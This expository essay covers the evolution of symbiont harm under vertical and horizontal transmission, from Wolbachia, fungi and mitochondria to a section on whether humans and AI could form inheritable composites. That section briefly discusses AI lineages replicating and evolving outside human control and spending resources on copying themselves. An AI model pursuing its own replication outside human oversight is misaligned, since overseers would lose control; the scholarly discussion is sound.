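Sanctions protect a host only if it can detect a failing partner and manage without it. A symbiont that passes from parent to offspring may need less policing, because it leaves descendants only if its host does. Biologists call this inheritance vertical transmission. It usually happens through the egg, though *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* also lists the placenta, breastfeeding and eggshells that the young eat. In horizontal transmission, symbionts reach new hosts by other routes, such as soil, water or contact between unrelated hosts.

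A bacterium that spreads only through its host's eggs has fewer descendants whenever it makes the host lay fewer eggs. If it can also infect the offspring of nearby hosts, it may leave more descendants by taking more from its own host and using the extra resources to make bacteria that spread to the others.

### How much harm pays

A simple formula shows how the two routes pull against each other. Let x be the harm a symbiont does, from 0 for none to 1 for a host that cannot reproduce at all. The symbiont's fitness is

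W = v(1 − x) + h√x

where v and h are the weights of vertical and horizontal transmission. The first term falls steadily as harm increases, because a host with a tenth fewer offspring passes on a tenth fewer symbionts. The second rises with diminishing returns. Going from no harm to 1% harm adds as much horizontal spread as going from 1% to 4%.

To find the best level of harm, take the rate at which W changes with x and set it to zero:

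−v + h/(2√x) = 0, so √x = h/(2v) and x = h²/(4v²)

Below this level, a symbiont that does slightly more harm gains more through horizontal transmission than it loses through vertical transmission, and above it the loss is greater than the gain. The result holds while h is less than 2v. When h is larger, the symbiont does best by taking everything from its host, even though the host then has no offspring.

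| Weight of horizontal transmission | Best level of harm | Host offspring remaining |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0 | 100% |
| h = v/2 | 1/16 | About 94% |
| h = v | 1/4 | 75% |

Because the formula squares h, halving horizontal transmission from v to v/2 cuts the harm by three-quarters. Inheritance can therefore restrain a symbiont considerably even when it is not the only route of transmission. The numbers don't come from a real organism, but the reasoning is typical of the trade-off theories that Steven Frank reviewed in *Models of Parasite Virulence* (1996).

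*Evolution of temperate pathogens* also concludes that a virus that cannot move to another host must be harmless to survive. If infected hosts have 1% fewer offspring than uninfected ones, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts falls to about 37% of its starting value in 100 generations. However, a virus can do some harm if it also helps its host in another way. Many inherited pathogens may also be dying out very slowly while new ones replace them, so finding a harmful one does not refute the theory.

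Being harmless is not enough if some offspring fail to inherit the symbiont. Let F be the number of eggs an infected female lays compared with an uninfected one, and μ the share of her eggs that miss the infection. A rare symbiont with no other way to spread increases only if

F(1 − μ) > 1

If 4% of eggs do not inherit the infection, infected females must lay at least 4.2% more eggs than uninfected females for the infection to persist. A symbiont that does not increase egg production this much must reach new hosts horizontally or put uninfected hosts at a disadvantage.

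### Enforcing inheritance in the laboratory

In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice forced bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, to pass only from a bacterium to its daughter cells. Kenkel and Bay (2018) recount in *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation* that the viruses became less harmful and lost the ability to spread horizontally. In 2006 Sachs and Wilcox did the opposite, enforcing horizontal transmission in algae that live in *Cassiopea* jellyfish. The algae multiplied faster inside their hosts, and the jellyfish grew and reproduced less.

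The results of another virus experiment did not fit the prediction. In *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) let a virus and its bacterial host evolve with different opportunities for horizontal transmission. The virus helped its host at the start, when infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones in small laboratory wells. A reviewer quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* found the results hard to interpret and pointed out that viruses with low or intermediate opportunities for horizontal transmission became more harmful than those that spread only horizontally. The inherited viruses may have been better for the bacteria they had evolved with than for others.

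Viruses and jellyfish algae were already adapted to living in their hosts. Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, started a new partnership by injecting bacteria into a strain of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* that normally has none. *Escherichia coli* multiplied so fast that the fungus walled off the infected parts, and none got into its spores. *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally in other strains of the fungus, got into a few spores.

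Giger and colleagues then enforced inheritance by growing each new generation only from spores that contained bacteria. At first, 6.3% of these spores germinated, compared with 63% of spores without bacteria. After ten rounds, 75% germinated, and the share of spores containing bacteria had risen from 0.01% to as much as 24.1%.

Most of the adaptation seems to have occurred in the fungus. The researchers found new mutations in the fungus but none in the bacteria. When they put the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88% of the spores germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair. Spores of the evolved pair also held fewer bacteria. Enforced inheritance can thus make a partnership less harmful through changes in the host, even if the symbiont does not evolve to do less harm.

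But the benefit of carrying bacteria came from the researchers, who discarded every spore without them. When the researchers stopped sorting, the original partnership almost disappeared within one round. The evolved partnership lasted four or five rounds, until spores without bacteria had crowded out the rest.

In *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism*, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a bacterium that mostly lives free in soil and water. Between 3% and 11% of the first infected spores germinated, compared with 52% for the uninjected fungus. After 20 rounds, 42% of infected spores in one line germinated, compared with 67% of the same line's uninfected spores. Some of the fungus's defence genes had also become less active. Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift towards commensalism,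 in which one partner benefits and the other is unaffected. That seems generous, because fungi with bacteria grew more slowly than before, and after 28 days of starvation only one of 288 infected spores germinated, compared with 93 of 288 uninfected ones.

### Fruit flies in California

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* and *Wolbachia*, the inherited bacterium that some wasps need to make eggs. In the 1980s a strain was spreading through California, and it covered more than 700 kilometres within a decade. Infected females in the laboratory laid 15–20% fewer eggs than uninfected ones. The infection spread anyway because of cytoplasmic incompatibility, which kills embryos when the father is infected and the mother is not.

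For *From Parasite to Mutualist* (2007), Weeks, Turelli and colleagues collected new flies in 2002 and 2004 and cured some of them with an antibiotic. In the 2004 flies, infected females now laid about 10% more eggs than cured ones. In a line kept in the laboratory since 1988, infected females were still at a disadvantage.

To find out which partner had changed, Weeks and colleagues crossed flies for five generations until the 1988 bacteria were in flies with 2004 genes and the 2004 bacteria were in flies with 1988 genes. The number of eggs depended on the flies' bacteria, not their own genes. The bacterium had become more beneficial to its host in less than 20 years, or roughly 200 fly generations. A new strain had probably not invaded, since the old and new bacteria were fully compatible and matched in the genes the researchers sequenced.

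Embryo killing did not weaken over the same period. In the laboratory, young infected males still caused the death of about 92% of uninfected females' eggs. Theory predicts this, because among mutually compatible strains, the one with the highest F(1 − μ) wins. Raising F from 0.9 to 1.0 improves a strain's fitness by about a tenth. The strength of incompatibility is not in the expression, so selection between hosts does not directly change it.

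Evidence from wild females is weaker. Infected females laid on average 8% fewer eggs than uninfected ones in four comparisons from 1988–89, and 3% more in five comparisons from 1992–93. The difference between the two periods was not quite statistically significant. Weeks and colleagues estimate that the improved bacteria had an advantage of about 5% in nature.

Inherited bacteria can also evolve to protect their hosts. In *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution*, Faria, Martins and colleagues (2016) bred another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, for survival after infection with a virus. Some variants of *Wolbachia* protect flies from viruses better than others, and particular variants took over the experimental populations completely.

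### Comparisons between species

In 1993 Allen Herre compared species of fig wasps that carry parasitic nematodes. When only one wasp enters a fig, her nematodes can infect only her own offspring, but when several wasps share a fig, the nematodes can also infect the offspring of the others. Herre found that nematodes did less harm in species whose wasps usually enter figs alone.

Fisher and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of 106 symbioses. Removing vertically transmitted bacteria lowered host fitness by an average of 52%, compared with 21% for horizontally transmitted ones. For bacteria that provide nutrients, the losses were 61% and 19%. The overall difference remained after the researchers accounted for similarities between related species.

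Like other removal experiments, these measure dependence rather than benefit, and hosts that inherit the same line of bacteria have longer to become dependent on it. Fisher and colleagues also included only bacteria with a reported benefit and left out those that manipulate their hosts' reproduction, so their survey cannot show how often inheritance makes a symbiont helpful.

Corals offer a more direct comparison because researchers can measure how much food their algae give them. About 85% of coral species acquire algae from the water, while others inherit them. Kenkel and Bay compared three species that inherit algae with three close relatives that do not, and traced the share of the algae's carbon that reached the coral. Two of the inheriting species received the largest shares, but the third did not fit the pattern. When the water warmed, the share tended to fall most in corals with more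 diverse algae. Kenkel and Bay studied only six species and added the diversity analysis after the experiment, so this result is only suggestive. It does point to competition among symbionts in the same host, which the formula for W leaves out.

### Relatives and rivals inside a host

If a host contains many unrelated strains, a strain that helps the host also helps competing strains. Inheritance reduces this problem because symbionts passed down the same family line for generations become close relatives. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019) used a model in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* to separate the effect of this relatedness from the direct effect of sharing a host's reproductive success.

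In their model, a symbiont invests a share y of its resources in helping its host. Helping slows its growth compared with other symbionts in the host. Selection leads to

y = RB/(RB + 1 − R), where B = s + f(1 − λ)

R is the relatedness of symbionts in the same host, which is 1 if they are genetically identical and 0 if they are no more alike than symbionts picked at random from the whole population. The share of transmission that is horizontal is λ, while s and f describe how strongly help improves the host's survival and its number of offspring. With s and f both equal to 1, the formula gives these levels of help:

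| Relatedness | All transmission vertical | All transmission horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Relatedness among symbionts matters far more here than the transmission route, but the route helps determine relatedness. If k symbionts found the population in each new host, then relatedness is R = 1/(1 + λ(k − 1)). With ten founders, R is 1 when all transmission is vertical (λ = 0) and 0.1 when it is all horizontal (λ = 1). With a single founder, R is 1 either way, so horizontally transmitted symbionts can evolve to be just as helpful as inherited ones. *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* adds that selection can favour hosts that raise the relatedness of their bacteria, because closely related bacteria waste less on fighting one another.

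This differs from the formula for W, in which horizontal transmission always increases harm, because the two models make different assumptions about how a symbiont leaves its host. The formula assumes that a symbiont spreads horizontally by using up its host, roughly as a virus does when it bursts the cells it infects. Leeks and colleagues assume that it spreads better from a host that survives, which is closer to a bacterium that leaks steadily from a healthy animal. Under their assumption, harming the host reduces both horizontal and vertical transmission.

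Many symbioses work well without inheritance. According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), most bacteria that benefit their hosts still spend part of their lives outside the host, as the partners of *Riftia* tubeworms and legumes do. Sanctions and partner choice can do much of what inheritance does elsewhere to keep symbionts cooperative.

### *Wolbachia* and males

*Wolbachia* lives in up to 70% of insect species, according to Miller (2013), in *Bugs in Transition*, and passes through eggs but not sperm. A son's success in reproducing is therefore worth nothing to the bacteria inside him, and *Wolbachia* gains from anything that gives infected mothers more infected daughters, even at the expense of males. *Winding paths to simplicity* lists four ways in which it alters insects' reproduction:

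- **Male killing.** Sons die, usually as embryos. Their sisters carry the same bacteria and may benefit from having more food or less competition.
- **Feminisation.** Genetic males develop as females and can pass on the bacteria.
- **Parthenogenesis.** Females produce daughters without mating. In wasps, for example, unfertilised eggs that would normally become sons become daughters instead.
- **Cytoplasmic incompatibility.** Bacteria in an infected female's eggs protect her embryos from the harm that an infected father would otherwise cause.

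Incompatibility can spread a harmful infection even when the bacteria pass only from parent to offspring. In Californian populations, incompatible eggs hatched about 55% as often as other eggs. If a share p of males is infected, an uninfected female therefore loses an average of 0.45p of her eggs. If infected females lay 10% fewer eggs but always pass on the infection, they leave more offspring than uninfected females when 0.45p exceeds 0.10, or when more than about 22% of males are infected. Below that level the infection declines, unless it also provides some benefit.

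Health programmes now use *Wolbachia* against dengue. The bacterium can spread itself through populations of *Aedes* mosquitoes and reduces their ability to transmit the virus (Martinez, Wairimu and Sinkins, 2026, *Rapid and convergent evolution of Wolbachia genomes in mosquito cell culture*).

Genes in the insect's nucleus pass through sons as well as daughters, so selection favours those that resist the bacteria. In the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*, male-killing *Wolbachia* had left about one male for every hundred females on two Samoan islands. Sylvain Charlat and colleagues reported in 2007 that a gene suppressing the male-killing had spread and brought the sexes close to equal numbers within about five years. Both the bacteria and the nuclear genes were inherited from parents, but only daughters passed on the bacteria. Mitochondria also pass through mothers, and can carry mutations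 that harm only males.

The *Wolbachia* strains that filarial worms depend on have evolved alongside their hosts. Those in insects and other arthropods are mainly reproductive parasites and have often switched host species, so over long periods they have not passed only from parent to offspring.

### What the symbiont gains from its host

An inherited symbiont benefits when its host has offspring that will pass it on, but not necessarily when the host itself is healthier. For example, one *Wolbachia* variant in laboratory fruit flies passes from mother to offspring but multiplies so heavily that it shortens the flies' lives. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, traced this to extra copies of a stretch of eight genes. Flies whose bacteria had more copies carried more bacteria and died sooner. An early death does little to reduce the bacteria's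 transmission if the mother has already laid most of her eggs, and bacteria that multiply faster can outnumber slower ones in the same fly.

The reproductive interests of symbiont and host align most closely when the symbiont has no other route to new hosts, the symbionts in each host are close relatives, and the host can pass them on. Even then, the symbiont depends more on the host to reproduce than the host does on the symbiont. The bacteria in Giger's fungus could reach the next generation only inside a spore, but the fungus could also reproduce through spores without bacteria, and did so as soon as the researchers stopped discarding those spores. The two partners are equally dependent only when offspring without the symbiont leave few or no descendants, as in aphids that lose *Buchnera*.

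## Whether a human and an AI could reproduce as one unit

An aphid's egg carries bacteria as well as the insect's own genes, so a young aphid starts life with both, whereas a human baby is born without an AI. Selection could act on human-AI composites only if they produced others like themselves. Rainey described in 2023 how a society could use laws to make this happen.

### Children who inherit an AI

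In the thought experiment, everyone must have a personal AI device that keeps learning from its user. Parents must copy what their device has learned onto a new one for their child. Rainey calls such imposed conditions a scaffold, and thinks nature can supply them too. For example, reeds spaced apart in a pond could keep mats of bacteria separate. If one mat died, cells from another could drift over and start a similar mat in its place. The bacteria would not need to have evolved a way to reproduce as a mat.

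To see how selection could work over two generations, suppose each mother passes a copy of her AI to all her children. One mother's AI has become good at finding work and child care, and she has four children. Another's has mostly learned to keep her entertained at home, and she has two. If half the children are girls, and they grow up to have families as large as their mothers', the first AI is passed through daughters to eight grandchildren and the second to two, a ratio of four to one. The advantage lasts beyond the mother only if her daughters' copies keep the learned behavior that produced it, rather than relearning everything from their new users.

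Rainey expects inheritance from one parent to work best, because mitochondria pass almost entirely through mothers. If they came from both parents, different lines would compete inside the same child, and harmful mutations could spread. Similarly, if a child's device merged both parents' AIs, a routine good at getting into merged copies could spread even if it made families worse off. Inheritance from one parent avoids this, but loses everything the other parent's AI has learned. It could also reproduce the bias seen in *Wolbachia*, since an AI that only mothers pass on gains nothing from the success of sons.

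A legal scaffold would also give power to whoever supervised the copying. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could secretly add algorithms that steer families towards its own goals. Selection would then act on variation that the state or group had already edited.

### Would selection deepen dependence?

Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people more dependent on their devices, until the pairs would stay together even without the law. A pair that works well together leaves more descendants, and more of them resemble it if the children and their devices reliably interact as the parent pair did.

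An experiment with red and green bacteria supports part of this argument. The researchers grew mixed communities in 60 small wells and repeatedly used half of them to start the next round. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green cells took over, but when they chose the wells with the most even mixtures, both colours were still there after 35 rounds. Selection can act on groups imposed by an experimenter, even when one member grows faster than the other. Rainey expects, based on mathematical models, that the two kinds of bacteria would come to need each other, but the experiment did not show this.

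A human and an AI could also work well together without losing the ability to work apart. If they did lose it, selection need not be the cause. A family whose AI had managed its money for generations might simply stop teaching its children how to do so.

Rainey thinks dependence could develop rapidly because AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds immediately. But selection on families takes generations, even if an AI may learn in minutes. If 1% of mothers have an AI that gives them 5% more daughters than other mothers, and every daughter inherits it, the ratio of these mothers to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. They reach half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations, which is roughly 2,600 years at 28 years per generation. Even with a 50% advantage, this would take about 300 years. If people become dependent on AI within a few decades,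 habit, schooling and competition will explain it better than differences in family size.

### Three routes to a composite

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey sets out three ways in which AI could become involved in human evolution.

| Kind of AI | How it continues | Whether human-AI composites reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI | Its makers keep updating it | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms lineages of its own, which vary and evolve | They could, if people became reliably tied to particular lineages |
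| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to their children as part of growing up | Yes |

Large language models broadly fit the description of lasting AI because retraining preserves improvements, so they change over time without having offspring. They could still affect human evolution by influencing whom people meet and how many children they have. A climate also affects who survives, but people and their climate do not reproduce as a unit. For the same reason, Rainey says that lasting AI cannot by itself create a new individual. It would come closest if institutions let people have children only while attached to a particular AI. Even then, only the human part of the composite would reproduce, under the AI's influence.

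AI that could replicate would be more like the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, because it would have a line of descent before it joined with people. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to having one. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry likens AI developers' current evolutionary methods to domestication, because people define the tests and decide which versions to copy.

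Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Such control would keep AI in the position of a domestic breed, but it would not rule out a composite, because the law in Rainey's thought experiment is also a form of human control over copying.

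Rainey calls inherited AI, which is the device scenario again, an autogenic transition, meaning one that arises from within a lineage, because people would have made the new component themselves. Most things a lineage produces never become part of a new individual. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and language and tools change how people live without giving them a new kind of offspring. A beaver's dam may outlast the beaver, but it remains part of the young beavers' surroundings. An inherited AI would differ from a dam if each family's version passed reliably to its children by a set rule and helped shape the children's development.

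Transmissible cancers show that a new lineage can begin inside an old one. A tumour that spreads between dogs descends from the cells of a dog that had cancer, and has evolved separately since. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have similar tumours. These cancers harm their hosts and have not joined them in a larger individual, so they are not a precedent for integration. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions for recognising a human-AI transition and does not predict one.

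### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey also suggests that firms could become composites. Firms vary and compete, but they seldom produce similar firms. That could change if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and run a similar business. Markets would then favour the firms that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects that such firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

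Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna developed the idea in a conference abstract published in June 2026, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Schönfeldt argues that most organisations do not replicate regularly because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are expensive. AI agents could make both cheaper, since they can learn from colleagues and then copy themselves. A new firm would start with copies of the agents and hire people where needed. If these mixed firms outperformed firms staffed only by people, they would earn the resources to replicate again. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and they are based on theory rather than observations of firms.

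Hiring is the weak point, because the new firm's AI descends from the old firm's AI, but its employees come from the general population rather than from the old firm's employees, much as each young *Riftia* tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the sea. Employees can also resign, join a competitor and have children who never work for either firm. A transition in individuality could therefore include a firm's routines, and perhaps its AI agents, without changing human reproduction.

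Such firms could still evolve, and evolution might make them unpleasant places to work. A routine that got more work out of people would spread if it helped firms start new ones, regardless of its effect on employees' families. Selection would then act on organisations that use people as replaceable parts, which is closer to Butler's picture of domesticated humans than to a merger of humans and AI.

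### How AI spreads today

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology notes that Rainey's 2023 paper came before the rapid rise of large language models. In it, Rainey pictured an AI that learned on each person's own device. Today one model serves a vast number of unrelated people, and its maker replaces it within months. Biologists would call this horizontal transmission, since a child gets the same model as the neighbours rather than one descended from the parents' model.

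If a company replaces its model every six months, a girl born today who has her first child at 28 will have lived through 56 models by then. Rapid turnover alone is not the obstacle, because *Buchnera* also goes through many generations in the life of one aphid. But new *Buchnera* descend from those already in the aphid, whereas a new AI model comes from outside the family and reaches everyone at about the same time. Each update would erase any differences between families' AIs unless something carried them over.

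A parent could pass on an AI's stored memories, settings and conversation histories by giving a child the account. It might contain twenty years of family records, which each new model could read. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, and that children with new phones may receive the same services. The heritable part of the AI would then be the records, and the model that reads them could be replaced. But children can delete the records or start again elsewhere. By the condition F(1 − μ) > 1 for inherited bacteria, an AI that gave families 5% more children would still decline if more than about 4.8% of children abandoned it and no outsiders adopted it.

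*Cognition spaces* (2026) also raises the possibility that human-AI pairs could become new units of selection. It describes ideas that computers copy easily and that move freely between human and artificial minds. This would give the ideas themselves plenty of room to evolve, but the more freely they moved, the fewer ideas a pair could pass on that other pairs didn't already have.

People and AI can affect each other's success without forming a unit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models them mathematically as two populations. Lineages of AI models multiply when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, and they compete for computing power and money. In the model, an AI can use resources to help people or to make more copies of itself. If its help benefits humanity in general, every AI lineage shares the gain, even those that gave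 no help, so selection does not favour helping. Selection can favour helping only if people direct support towards the AI systems that helped them, for example by restoring those first after a failure that disables many copies at once.

An inherited AI would face less of this difficulty. If it helped a family raise more children, those children would carry copies of it, and its own lineage would get much of the benefit. At present, an AI that helps a family raise children does little to increase its numbers relative to other AIs, because the children may use whatever AI is popular when they grow up.

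### Why human groups make poor individuals

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, asks whether human societies have become individuals the way ant colonies have. The first difficulty is that societies have no clear boundaries. One person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members, so it is hard to say which group would be subject to selection.

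McShea also argues that societies mostly succeed by lasting or growing, and rarely by producing daughter societies. A grove of aspens can spread across a hillside as one plant, but complex adaptations usually evolve when many offspring carry different variations at the same time. People's specialisation is also reversible, since a firefighter may become a pianist, while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. The members of a new individual tend to lose parts, as mitochondria lost genes, but people show little sign of this, and a person might survive alone in the wild, which none of that person's cells could do.

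These arguments concern social groups, and McShea does not discuss AI. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) present them as reasons to believe that no human transition is under way or likely soon, but McShea takes no strong stand and admits that the evidence is mostly impressionistic. A person with an inherited AI would have clearer boundaries than a society and would reproduce whenever people had children. The problem of distinguishing growth from reproduction applies more directly to firms. A supermarket chain grows when it opens a branch, but the branch is an offspring only if it can fail independently of the chain and can found similar businesses of its own.

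Firms and cultures change much faster than families, which weakens the objection that selection on human groups is too slow. Thousands of AI-run firms could start and fail within one human generation. McShea also allows that cultural inheritance could produce a new individual as genetic inheritance could, so a human-AI composite could form without changes in human genes.

Speed does not settle who the parents are, however. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers the lack of reproduction the most serious of McShea's objections, and adds the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that a cultural trait often has no identifiable parent because people learn from many others and from their own experience. AI could partly remove this problem, because a computer can copy a firm's routines exactly into a new firm and record where they came from. But if the new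 firm then borrowed from competitors and bought each new model from the same supplier as they did, it would soon resemble its competitors as much as its parent. Some of the speed of business comes from such borrowing.

Competition between groups can affect which strategies spread even when groups have no offspring. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use AI either to complement their own skills or to substitute for them, and who adopt these strategies by imitation. In one well-mixed population, only substitution survives. When people live in separate groups and copy successful strategies more often from their own group than from others, complementary use can win because groups that practise it have better average skills.

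### Facts that would show a composite reproducing

To show that a family and its AI reproduce as one unit, researchers would need records covering at least two generations. Children would have to keep a version of their parents' AI when they could easily have a different one, and their pairings with it would have to resemble their parents' pairings more than they resemble those of other people using the same model. Some inherited versions would also have to lead to larger surviving families. A correlation between AI version and family size would not be enough, since rich parents might have both better AI and a different number of children. Giving copies of one family's AI to unrelated families at random could show whether the AI itself affected family size.

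Researchers could test whether new businesses descend from particular older ones by recording where each firm's AI and routines came from, then comparing the firm with its parent and with unrelated firms that buy from the same supplier. They would also have to count the new firms each firm founded, separately from its sales or number of employees. They would need to follow the employees too, to find out whether people had become part of what reproduced. If workers moved freely between lines of firms and raised children outside them, only the organisation would have reproduced.

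Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable signs that an AI system has become capable of evolving. A system could show these signs while evolving entirely apart from people. Showing that people and AI had formed a composite would also require evidence that they left more descendants together than separately, and a full transition would require that they could no longer reproduce apart.

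A further test would be to remove the scaffold. If a country repealed a law like the one in Rainey's thought experiment, families might keep copying their AIs to their children because it helped them, or they might buy new ones. The partnership in Giger's fungus broke down soon after the researchers stopped enforcing it. Rainey expects groups of people held together by imposed breeding rules to fail in much the same way, because individuals would gain by breaking rules that harmed them. Parents who could get their children a better AI than their own would have the same reason to stop copying.

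## Conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes

Some mitochondrial genes still spread at the expense of the organism that carries them, even though mitochondria can no longer live outside their hosts. This dependence keeps the partners together without any law or experimenter, so we would expect conflict to have ended here if it has ended in any merger.

Biologists call such genes selfish, meaning that they become more common while making their carriers less fit, without implying any motive. Havird, Forsythe and colleagues (2019), in *Selfish Mitonuclear Conflict*, trace the problem to two sources. Every cell has many copies of the mitochondrial genome, which compete with one another. Also, most animals and plants inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so selection does little to remove mitochondrial genes that harm males.

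### Competition inside the cell

A human cell may contain hundreds of mitochondria, each with several copies of its DNA. A copy that replicates faster than the others becomes more common in that cell even if it no longer helps release energy, because the normal copies keep the cell functioning. The evolutionary biologist David Haig called this the "tragedy of the cytoplasmic commons", in which each copy gains from its own replication while all of them share the benefits of a working cell.

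Baker's yeast can survive without respiration by fermenting sugar, which makes it useful for studying this competition. Occasionally a yeast cell loses a large piece of its mitochondrial DNA and can no longer respire. Its descendants grow slowly and form small colonies, so researchers call them petites. Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, so crossing a petite with a normal cell brings damaged and intact mitochondrial DNA together in one cell.

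Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues crossed 22 petite strains with normal yeast in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* (2025). Between 19.4% and 90.2% of the offspring were petites, depending on the strain. An older strain produced about 99% petites.

Petites had more copies of mitochondrial DNA per cell than normal yeast, so each cross began with more damaged copies than normal ones. To test whether this explained the results, Kashko and colleagues simulated the crosses using the measured copy numbers and assuming that both kinds of DNA replicated equally well. Most strains produced more petites than the simulation predicted, so the damaged DNA probably also had an advantage inside the cell. It is unclear why. Shorter DNA should take less time to copy, but the strains that had lost the most DNA did not produce more petites than the others.

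Petites rarely take over large populations, because cells that respire grow faster. Kashko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a harmful mitochondrial variant displaced the normal one in small yeast populations but not in larger ones. In small populations, genetic drift weakens selection between cells but not competition within each cell.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* needs respiration, so a badly damaged mitochondrial genome can persist in it only alongside normal copies. One such genome, uaDf5, has a deletion spanning four protein-coding genes and seven genes for RNA. Worms carrying it respire less, develop more slowly and have fewer young. Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) measured how uaDf5 fared within worms and between them in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*.

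The uaDf5 mutation spread within individual worms. The researchers followed 30 family lines, kept apart so that they did not compete. The share of damaged copies fell between parent and embryo but rose as the young grew, and by adulthood it was higher on average than in their parents. But normal worms outcompeted carriers when the two lived on the same plates for ten generations, and the proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. In populations where every worm was a carrier, the share of damaged copies stayed near 60%, which Gitschlag and colleagues think is roughly where selection within worms and selection between worms balance.

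The worm's response to failing mitochondria seems to help uaDf5 spread. Its cells make more mitochondrial DNA, which adds damaged copies as well as normal ones. Havird and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because poor performance leads to more replication. When Gitschlag and colleagues diluted the worms' food a hundredfold, however, the share of damaged copies no longer rose as the young grew.

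Selection between worms can also be too weak to stop a harmful deletion. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which a different deletion reached 90% of the mitochondrial DNA copies within cells while significantly reducing the worms' fitness.

### Harm to males

Like *Wolbachia*, a mitochondrial mutation that harms sons can spread if it helps daughters even slightly. It can also become common by chance if it doesn't affect daughters. Biologists call this the mother's curse.

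The clearest cases are in plants. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, but in hundreds of species some plants carry a mitochondrial gene that stops them making pollen. These plants can put more resources into seeds, which is how their mitochondria reach the next generation. The English botanist Dan Lewis was among the first to describe this conflict clearly, according to the review *Selfish genetic elements*.

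Suppose an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants, while a male-sterile plant produces 110 seeds and fathers none. A mitochondrial gene gets into every seed its plant produces, so a mitochondrial gene for male sterility reaches 110 seeds instead of 100 and spreads. A single copy of a nuclear gene gets into half the seeds a plant produces or fathers, so it reaches 100 seeds from an ordinary plant but only 55 from a male-sterile one. A nuclear gene that stopped pollen production would have to at least double the number of seeds the plant produces to spread.

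As male-sterile plants become common, each plant that still makes pollen fathers more seeds. If 90 plants out of 100 are male-sterile, and the other ten make enough pollen for all 100, those ten father all 10,900 seeds, or 1,090 each. A nuclear gene in one of the ten passes to about 595 seeds, compared with 55 for one in a male-sterile plant. Selection therefore strongly favours nuclear genes that restore pollen. Patel, Miriyala and colleagues (2016), in *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility*, explain that these restorer genes make proteins that act on the mitochondrial gene's RNA and neutralise it.

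If every plant in a population has both the sterility gene and a restorer, they all make pollen and the conflict is hidden. Crossing them with plants that lack the restorer reveals it, because some of the offspring make no pollen.

Patel and colleagues looked for similar mutations in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In 12 laboratory lines, they mated females only with males from the original stock for 35 generations. Any harm that mitochondrial mutations did to the females' brothers therefore did not affect the next generation, and the nuclear genes had little chance to evolve a remedy. In one line, the males came to father fewer offspring. Nearly all of that line's mitochondrial DNA had a mutation in a gene for part of cytochrome c oxidase, an enzyme in the respiratory chain.

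Males with the mutation were almost completely sterile when raised at 29°C, and their sperm formed tangled clumps. The enzyme was about 20% less active in both sexes, but females had normal fertility and lifespans. Patel and colleagues then crossed females carrying the mutation with males from other fly strains. Nuclear genes from most of these strains partly or fully restored their sons' fertility.

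This mutation harms only males, but it is a poor example of selfishness. It was already in 59% of the original stock's mitochondrial DNA, so it may have taken over one line by chance, and it gave females no measurable benefit. Havird and colleagues count the mother's curse as true conflict only if females gain. They cite another fruit fly mutation that became more common in laboratory populations because it raised female fitness, even though it lowered male fertility.

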